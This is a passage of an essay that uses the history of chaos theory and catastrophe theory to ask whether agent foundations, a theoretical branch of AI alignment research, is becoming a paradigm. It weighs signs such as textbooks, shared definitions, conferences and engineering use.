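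Albert Libchaber and Jean Maurer looked for this ratio in a Rayleigh–Bénard cell of liquid helium and got $3.5 \pm 1.5$. This was consistent with Feigenbaum's theory, but also with a ratio of 2 or 5. The theory spread quickly partly because Feigenbaum had used mathematics that people who studied phase transitions already knew. Doyne Farmer, another early chaos researcher, said it gave work to "a whole army of unemployed critical phenomena people".

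Textbooks followed in 1983 and 1984 and repeatedly used a few examples, including Lorenz's butterfly-shaped attractor and the doubling cycles. Kellert's *A Philosophical Evaluation of the Chaos Theory "Revolution"* (1993) cites a count of zero full-length books on chaos in 1980 and 125 books or conference reports by 1990. The zero depends on what counts as a book about chaos, since Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico cite two from 1980 on closely related mathematics.

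### Better predictions and better understanding

*Quick look* (Van Nostrand and Altair, 2024) checks the most often cited applications of chaos theory, and the clearest practical success among them is weather forecasting. Forecasters used to run their best model once, using their best measurements, and publish the result. Since the early 1990s, the major national agencies have run the model many times from slightly different starting points. If 30 out of 50 runs contain a storm, people can prepare for one even if the single best guess is a calm day. But some forecasters had already suggested running several forecasts before Lorenz published his equations, and Altair wasn't sure how much the change depended on the mathematics of chaos.

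Other applications of chaos theory did less well. Altair found no serious use for it in cryptography, and Van Nostrand found that a measure of irregularity derived from it never succeeded commercially for monitoring fetal heartbeats or anaesthesia. The two wrote that they changed their minds about the theory's importance after every five hours of work.

Ecologists were slower to adopt chaos theory. Van Nostrand had been taught it in an ecology course and assumed it was standard, but later learned that her professor was one of only two or three ecologists who took it seriously at the time. For *Chaos Theory in Ecology*, she interviewed Stephen Munch and Tanya Rogers, who study fisheries at the US ocean and weather agency. They use a method from physics in which past values of one quantity stand in for other, unmeasured quantities. For example, someone who has no data on what a fish eats can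 predict its population better from the last several years of counts than from last year's alone. Munch said that in simulations their predictions were usually 20 to 50 percent more accurate than those of standard models. It is harder to know whether the method improves the management of real fisheries, and the results of his experiment on wild shrimp won't be available until 2041.

The gain in understanding is easier to establish. Scientists learned that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, and they can now tell in advance which systems will be hard to predict. As Altair pointed out, nobody tries to forecast the weather on a particular day a year from now. Understanding of this kind can also save money. Telephone companies were trying to eliminate errors by using more and more powerful lines until Benoit Mandelbrot, who later developed the mathematics of fractals, showed that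 some errors would always occur. The companies then had reason to send information redundantly, so that the receiver could correct the errors.

Ruelle said he and his colleagues had witnessed "a change of paradigms", but many mathematicians saw only new uses for a theory that went back to Poincaré. Kellert agreed with neither view. Kuhn's revolutions replace an established theory with an incompatible one, and chaos theory did not replace one, because chaotic systems obey Newton's laws. But it did change which problems scientists found interesting and what they accepted as a solution. Kellert thought this looked more like a new science reaching maturity, but said nobody could yet tell whether chaos theory had supplied an exemplar for the study of turbulence. Failing to qualify as a revolution doesn't count much against chaos theory, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific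 Revolutions* (2009) reports that people dispute whether any strictly Kuhnian revolution has ever happened.

Sixty years after Lorenz's paper, philosophers still disagree about how to define chaos, but researchers who study it share examples and methods anyway. Agent foundations might also mature without an agreed definition of an agent.

### Six signs in agent foundations

By the mid-1980s chaos theory had introductory books, standard exercises and results that people in other fields built on. Scientists far from meteorology used Lorenz's ideas, and people who had started from rival approaches accepted Feigenbaum's number. Most use by engineers and forecasters came later. Anyone can look for the same signs in agent foundations, but we can infer little about the near future from their absence. In 1973, four years before the New York conference, an observer at the Brussels meeting would have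 found almost none of them in chaos theory.

Meetings are a weaker sign, because people can meet without sharing a theory, as they did in Brussels. Agent foundations now has regular meetings. Carnegie Mellon University hosted a five-day conference in 2025, and Iliad announced the 2026 conference, held from 2 to 6 March, for about 35 people. Iliad also runs the larger ILIAD conference, which began in the summer of 2024. Its 2025 edition, ODYSSEY, had more than 100 participants, and Iliad planned for 150 to 200 in Berkeley in August 2026. Agent foundations is only one of its topics, so these figures mostly reflect interest in theory generally. A symposium on machine learning and algorithmic information theory (the mathematics of program length behind AIXI) reached its third year in 2026, with AI safety as its theme.

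The 35 people at Carnegie Mellon would be enough to form one of Kuhn's small communities. The announcement of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* listed more than a dozen topics, including infra-Bayesian learning theory and the natural abstraction hypothesis. The next year's announcement listed six, with broader names such as "Learning Theory" and "Abstractions and World Models". People may have begun to see separate programmes as parts of the same subjects, or someone may just have written a shorter announcement. Few people work on any one of these programmes. Shallow Review estimates, for example, that natural abstractions has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

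The field has no standard introductory text. The *Agent foundations* page on LessWrong, last edited on 6 September 2026, introduces the subject as a set of "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents" and takes most of them from *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 essay. In May 2026 a reader was still asking there for papers on general formalisations of agency. There is more teaching material on the mathematics the field uses. An online course in learning theory started recruiting in January 2025, and Vanessa Kosoy posted lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers that October.

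Newcomers can also learn by working with someone more experienced. Altair's group, Dovetail, advertised its first fellowship in September 2024, published a retrospective in March 2025 and opened applications for another round that August. By January 2026 it was inviting people to the new fellows' talks. In 2026 Iliad planned three runs of a month-long course in London for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or computer science. The course covers several subjects, including agent foundations, interpretability and the theory of reinforcement learning, and its best students can go on to a mentored fellowship. These programmes help newcomers get started, but they don't necessarily teach them the same solved problems.

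There is better evidence that people use definitions they did not invent. In *Research Reflections*, Abram Demski compares his own way of representing uncertain quantities with Sam Eisenstat's. He decided that Eisenstat's was better and wanted to rewrite his own ideas in it. His willingness to give up a favourite tool is better evidence of a shared framework than praise for a colleague's work would be. However, the two are close colleagues, and Demski also found that he had developed one of Scott Garrabrant's ideas in a way Garrabrant had not intended. Even the names are unsettled. A commenter thought researchers were renaming Garrabrant's "finite factored sets" to "factored space models", because the sets don't need to be finite, and hoped they would finish before the idea became popular.

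People also build on older results. In September 2026, for example, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began a series of posts that starts from logical induction, which is ten years old. Marcus Ogren published a variant of Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2025, four years after the original. Kosoy has mentored newcomers through several programmes, so her own students may account for some of the spread of her ideas.

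Acceptance by rivals is much rarer. At least two papers from Kosoy's programme appeared in 2025 in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, which mainly publishes papers from mainstream conferences. The conferences' referees can judge whether a theorem is correct and interesting, but not whether it solves a problem about agents that Wentworth or Wyeth would recognise. Learning theorists outside the field may offer a better test. For its 2026 workshop *Learning in an Agentic World*, TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, invited them to work on the foundations of AI agents, whose decisions affect the data they later learn from. If participants began using credal sets or natural latents because their own work needed them, that would be better evidence than another paper by people close to the inventors.

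Engineers have barely begun to use the theory. In July 2026 Matt Dellago and others announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that works on AIXI and on AI systems that keep learning. It aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could destroy humanity, and to build prototypes of safety measures based on theory. If a prototype works, the next question will be whether engineers could have built it just as well without the theory.

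| Sign | State in 2026 | What would count as a change |
|---|---|---|
| A standard introductory text | An essay from 2018, and separate material for each approach | Groups with different approaches teach from the same book |
| Definitions in use beyond their inventors | Some borrowing, mostly among people who know one another | A group with no ties to the inventors needs a definition for its own work |
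| Problems whose solutions rivals accept | Outside referees accept theorems, but rival groups have no agreed problems | Supporters of several approaches agree that someone has solved a problem they had all named beforehand |
| Exercises for newcomers | A month-long course, an online course and fellowships | Students from different programmes get the same exercises and agree on the answers |
| Results that others build on | Short chains, such as new work on logical induction | A theorem relies on several earlier ones from different groups |
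| Use by engineers | AIXI Labs plans prototypes | A company changes a system because of a theorem and can show that the change helped |

The field has made the most progress on definitions and results, mainly within small circles. The third and sixth signs would be the most informative because they are the hardest to produce by organising more events. ILIAD tickets are free, and the London course covers travel and housing, so attendance at either is weak evidence that people find the theory useful.

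### A quick transition and a slow one

In one possible transition, someone publishes a framework and most groups restate their work in it within two or three years. Turing's definition of computation produced this kind of change. The second sign would appear first, as people dropped their own definitions, followed by a rush of new results in the common language. A textbook could follow soon afterwards.

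But a framework can also spread quickly because important people support it. In the early 1970s René Thom, one of France's most eminent mathematicians, and his allies promoted catastrophe theory, which describes how gradual changes in conditions can cause sudden jumps. They used it to model subjects ranging from heartbeats to social behaviour. Between about 1977 and 1980, critics attacked them for claiming too much, ignoring what specialists already knew and refusing to be constrained by experiments. The theory lost most of its reputation, and Thom later called it "a shipwreck" sociologically. Some of its methods survived in the study of chaos.

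Ruelle was Thom's colleague and shared some of his methods. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico point out that his work on turbulence differed from most of catastrophe theory because it made predictions measurably different from those of earlier accounts, which experimenters could test, and because he made contact with people who studied fluids. An early observer who went only by the number of enthusiastic mathematicians might have expected catastrophe theory to do better.

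Agent foundations could repeat this mistake if a large funder or an AI company chose one framework. Suppose a company required every safety report to describe its models as infra-Bayesian agents. Researchers who wanted jobs there would learn the formalism, universities might offer courses in it, and within a few years it would look like a paradigm. A better test is whether researchers use the framework when nobody is paying them to. If someone with a rival theory used infra-Bayesian methods to finish a proof, that would be stronger evidence of a paradigm than any number of required reports.

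In a slow transition, groups would keep their own formalisms for years. Courses would teach several of them, students would try each on the same test cases, and theorems would gradually connect them. Chaos theory developed more like this. Researchers from different fields could compare their work on Rayleigh–Bénard cells before most of them shared the same mathematics. A precise version of the agent that goes out to buy milk might serve the same purpose in agent foundations, if several groups had their own reasons to care about it.

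Slow merging can be misleading too. People who take the same course will use the same words whether or not the words help them solve anything. Iliad runs the larger conference, the London course and a fellowship, and took applications for the 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon. If participants come to favour the same topics, this may partly reflect how one organisation chooses speakers and students. A fairer test would give people from two separate programmes problems that neither programme had taught, and check whether they could recognise each other's correct solutions, which would show that they had learned more than a vocabulary.

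Prestige may also determine which approaches people remember. In 1973 Christian Mira organised a conference in Toulouse for researchers who studied chaos with computers and engineering methods. Mathematicians then valued pure mathematics more highly, and Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico think this is one reason histories of the subject have tended to leave out Mira's tradition. A textbook on agent foundations could similarly make the field look more unified than it is by omitting approaches that lost the competition for students and money.

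Agreement influenced by money and fashion isn't necessarily empty, though. The French state paid for some of the research that brought physicists into the study of fluids, and a poor job market pushed others into new fields, where some of them did useful work. Van Nostrand and Altair also suspect that researchers in unproductive fields advertise their links to chaos, while those in productive fields don't. For example, Wikipedia's page on fractals described many applications that never caught on but did not mention the fractal antennas in mobile phones.

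Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico concluded in 2002 that chaos theory no longer existed as a single meeting place for different sciences, although its ideas had become commonplace. They called the transition "both ephemeral and irreversible". Agent foundations could disappear in the same way if its definitions entered machine learning textbooks and its researchers took jobs in other departments. The number of conferences would then be a misleading measure of its success.
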